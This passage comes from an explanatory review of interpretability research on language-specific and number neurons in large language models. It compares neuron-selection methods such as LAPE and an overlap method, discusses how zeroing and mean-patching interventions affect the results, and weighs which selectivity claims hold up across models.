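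With zeroing, the overlap method's advantage over LAPE per neuron shrinks from 4.9 to about 2.4 times, and its total damage is slightly less than LAPE's. About half of its reported advantage per neuron therefore depends on the type of intervention.

Most of the neurons selected for English are nearly off on English text, so zeroing them changes almost nothing, while mean-patching switches them on.

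The Spanish figures are harder to explain because mean-patching does eleven times as much damage as zeroing. The two should be almost the same, since the selected Spanish neurons have an average activation of 1.17 on Spanish and −0.01 on the other languages. The extra damage probably comes from a small minority of neurons that are off in Spanish and strongly active in other languages. If so, much of the effect comes from adding signals for other languages rather than removing signals for Spanish.

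An experiment on generated text supports the idea that these two kinds of neuron have different functions. The researchers tried to switch Llama 3.1 8B from one language to another by patching the neurons for both languages. Switching from English into another language worked in 75% of cases when they patched the English neurons that are normally off in English, compared with 15% for the neurons that are active in English and 1% for LAPE's. Switching into English worked at least 96% of the time with LAPE's neurons or the ones that are active in English, but 71% of the time with the ones that are normally off.

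The overlap method also finds a much smaller gap in neuron counts between English and the other languages. LAPE finds 7 to 17 times as many neurons for each of the other languages as for English. If we include neurons that belong to more than one language, the overlap method finds 264 for English and between 347 and 999 for each of the others, or 1.3 to 3.8 times as many. English still has the fewest, as Tang and colleagues observed.

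The method finds only 27 neurons that respond only to Chinese, and patching them barely raises the loss. But 232 neurons respond to both Chinese and Japanese, and patching those raises the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. Nearly all the "Chinese" neurons in this model respond to at least one other language.

### Why firing rates fail for the full activation

These results use only the gate half of each activation. Selecting neurons by the product of the gate value and the up-projection output instead reduced LAPE's selectivity (the ratio of damage on the target language to damage elsewhere) by 74% to 86% across two models and two test collections. The overlap method's selectivity fell by 29% to 50%.

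An example shows how firing rates can miss a selective neuron here. Suppose the gate reading is positive on 90% of French tokens and 10% of other tokens, and the up reading is positive half the time in every language, independently of the gate. The product is positive when both readings have the same sign:

French: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5

other languages: 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5

The neuron has the same firing rate everywhere, so LAPE gives it the worst possible score. Yet its activation is usually large on French, whether positive or negative, and usually close to zero on everything else, because SiLU makes negative gate values small. The two distributions have very different widths, so they overlap little.

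The paper's comparison shows that the sign of an activation is a bad measure of whether a gated neuron is active, but it doesn't rule out firing rates. A simple fix would be to count a neuron as active when the absolute value of its activation exceeds a threshold.

The 50% to 71% figure also applies only when the researchers selected neurons by the product but patched the gate value. When they patched the product as well, the overlap method kept 14% to 36% of its original selectivity and LAPE kept 12% to 19%. The overlap method was still 11 to 36 times as selective as LAPE, but its results depend on whether one measures and patches the gate value or the product.

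### Using language neurons to improve a model

*Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adjusting the neurons thought to handle a language, such as Vietnamese, makes a model better at tasks in that language. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo on a task in English, then tested them in another language with that language's neurons set to a fixed value, such as their average activation on Wikipedia text in the language.

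No version gained as much as one percentage point on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. With LAPE's neurons in Llama, the best result for Urdu was 70.4%, up from 70.0%, and every version lowered the score for Vietnamese. Training only the language neurons didn't help either, and training random neurons gave similar results.

The effect on question answering depended strongly on the method used to choose the neurons. With no neurons changed, Llama answered 56% of the Chinese questions exactly right. Setting LAPE's neurons to their averages reduced this to 10%, while doing the same to neurons from a second method raised it to 61%. The two methods picked largely different neurons. As Mondal and colleagues describe it, the second method ranks neurons by how often they exceed a high threshold in one language, without comparing that language with others. A neuron that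 is strongly active on any text could therefore rank near the top for every language.

In question answering, zeroing LAPE's neurons lowered the share of exactly right answers by 9 to 33 percentage points in all six combinations of model and language, so the models evidently use these neurons. The paper's conclusion that zeroing language neurons doesn't greatly harm task performance is true of the sentence task but not of question answering.

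The failure to improve performance is not strong evidence against language neurons. A Vietnamese detector is already active on Vietnamese text, so setting it to its usual value adds no information and removes any other information its variation carried. The experiments do count against the stronger claim that a language's neurons are a separate module that one can turn up to improve the model's command of the language.

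### Concept, language and number neurons in 17 models

Wu and colleagues tested several kinds of reported selectivity in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. In one model, neurons chosen for concepts such as Paris still separated text about their concept from other text by about 2 standard deviations on new data, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92 if the activations are normally distributed. But the separation for several neurons fell below the level found for made-up concepts, so researchers would need to check each neuron separately. The neurons were also poor tools for steering the model. Fixing one at a high value made the text worse without introducing the concept, whereas adding a direction to the residual stream could steer a story towards Paris.

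When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by activation times gradient, selectivity was much more common for Chinese than for English. This asymmetry disappeared when they ranked neurons by activation size, with selectivity equally common for both languages, although they describe the asymmetry as flipping.

Such an asymmetry could arise if one language is more fragile than the other. In Llama 3.1 70B, zeroing the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 8.8 more than the loss on English. Zeroing the English neurons also hurt Chinese more, by 4.2. These figures would result if both interventions hurt Chinese by 6.5 more than English, and targeting a language added 2.3 to the damage on that language. Adding a model's two selectivity scores, here 8.8 and −4.2, cancels the difference in fragility. The sum was significantly positive in all 17 models.

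Language selectivity therefore survives, at least for groups of neurons ranked by activation times gradient. The evidence is fairly thin, with 32 sentences per language for selecting neurons and 12 for testing them. The comparison also included only two languages, so it can't distinguish a Chinese neuron from one that responds to both Chinese and Japanese. Most of the "Chinese" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B may respond to both.

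Number neurons show even more clearly that how neurons are selected shapes the result. The researchers gave the models sentences such as "The number is 17" for every number from 1 to 40. The activation of some neurons rises or falls steadily with the number, while others respond most to numbers near a preferred value, as some neurons in animal brains do. Ranking neurons by their correlation with the number found only the steady kind, because a neuron with a symmetrical peak in the middle of the range has a correlation of zero.

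When Wu and colleagues instead ranked neurons by how well a quadratic curve fitted them, between 0% and 43% of the top 30 neurons in each model had a peak or a trough inside the range. Such neurons were common in Llama, Phi and Mistral and rare among the top neurons in Qwen. A quadratic has only one turning point, so this method can also miss selective neurons. For example, a quadratic would poorly fit a neuron that responds to every multiple of ten.

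One control repeated the test with spelled-out words to check whether the neurons respond to numbers or just to digits. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, these neurons' responses to digits and words correlated at about 0.6 to 0.7 on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 for random neurons. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B peaks near 18 in both formats, with a correlation of 0.96. Many of these neurons therefore respond to more than the form of the digits, but the modest gap over random neurons suggests that the format still matters.

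### Which claims survive

There is strong evidence that some neurons are selective. The shared JavaScript neuron distinguishes JavaScript from several other programming languages on new data, and many simpler neurons reliably detect a word, a letter or a grammatical feature. The evidence is nearly as strong that some groups of neurons matter more to one language, or to a few related languages, because several selection methods and interventions give consistent results.

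Claims about how many neurons a language has are much weaker. The count for English in Llama 3.1 8B can be 61, 188 or 264, depending on the method and whether it includes shared neurons. Claims that a model's number neurons are all of one kind, or that Chinese has dedicated neurons and English doesn't, are also much weaker.

One of the findings Wu and colleagues tested held up in every model. A linear probe could estimate a city's latitude and longitude from the hidden state of its name, explaining roughly half of the variation for cities outside its training data. The probe uses the whole hidden state, so the researchers didn't have to choose individual neurons or decide how strongly to change them. Wu and colleagues argue that those choices made the other findings fragile. Format can distort probe results too, but probes don't depend on finding one exceptional neuron among hundreds of thousands.
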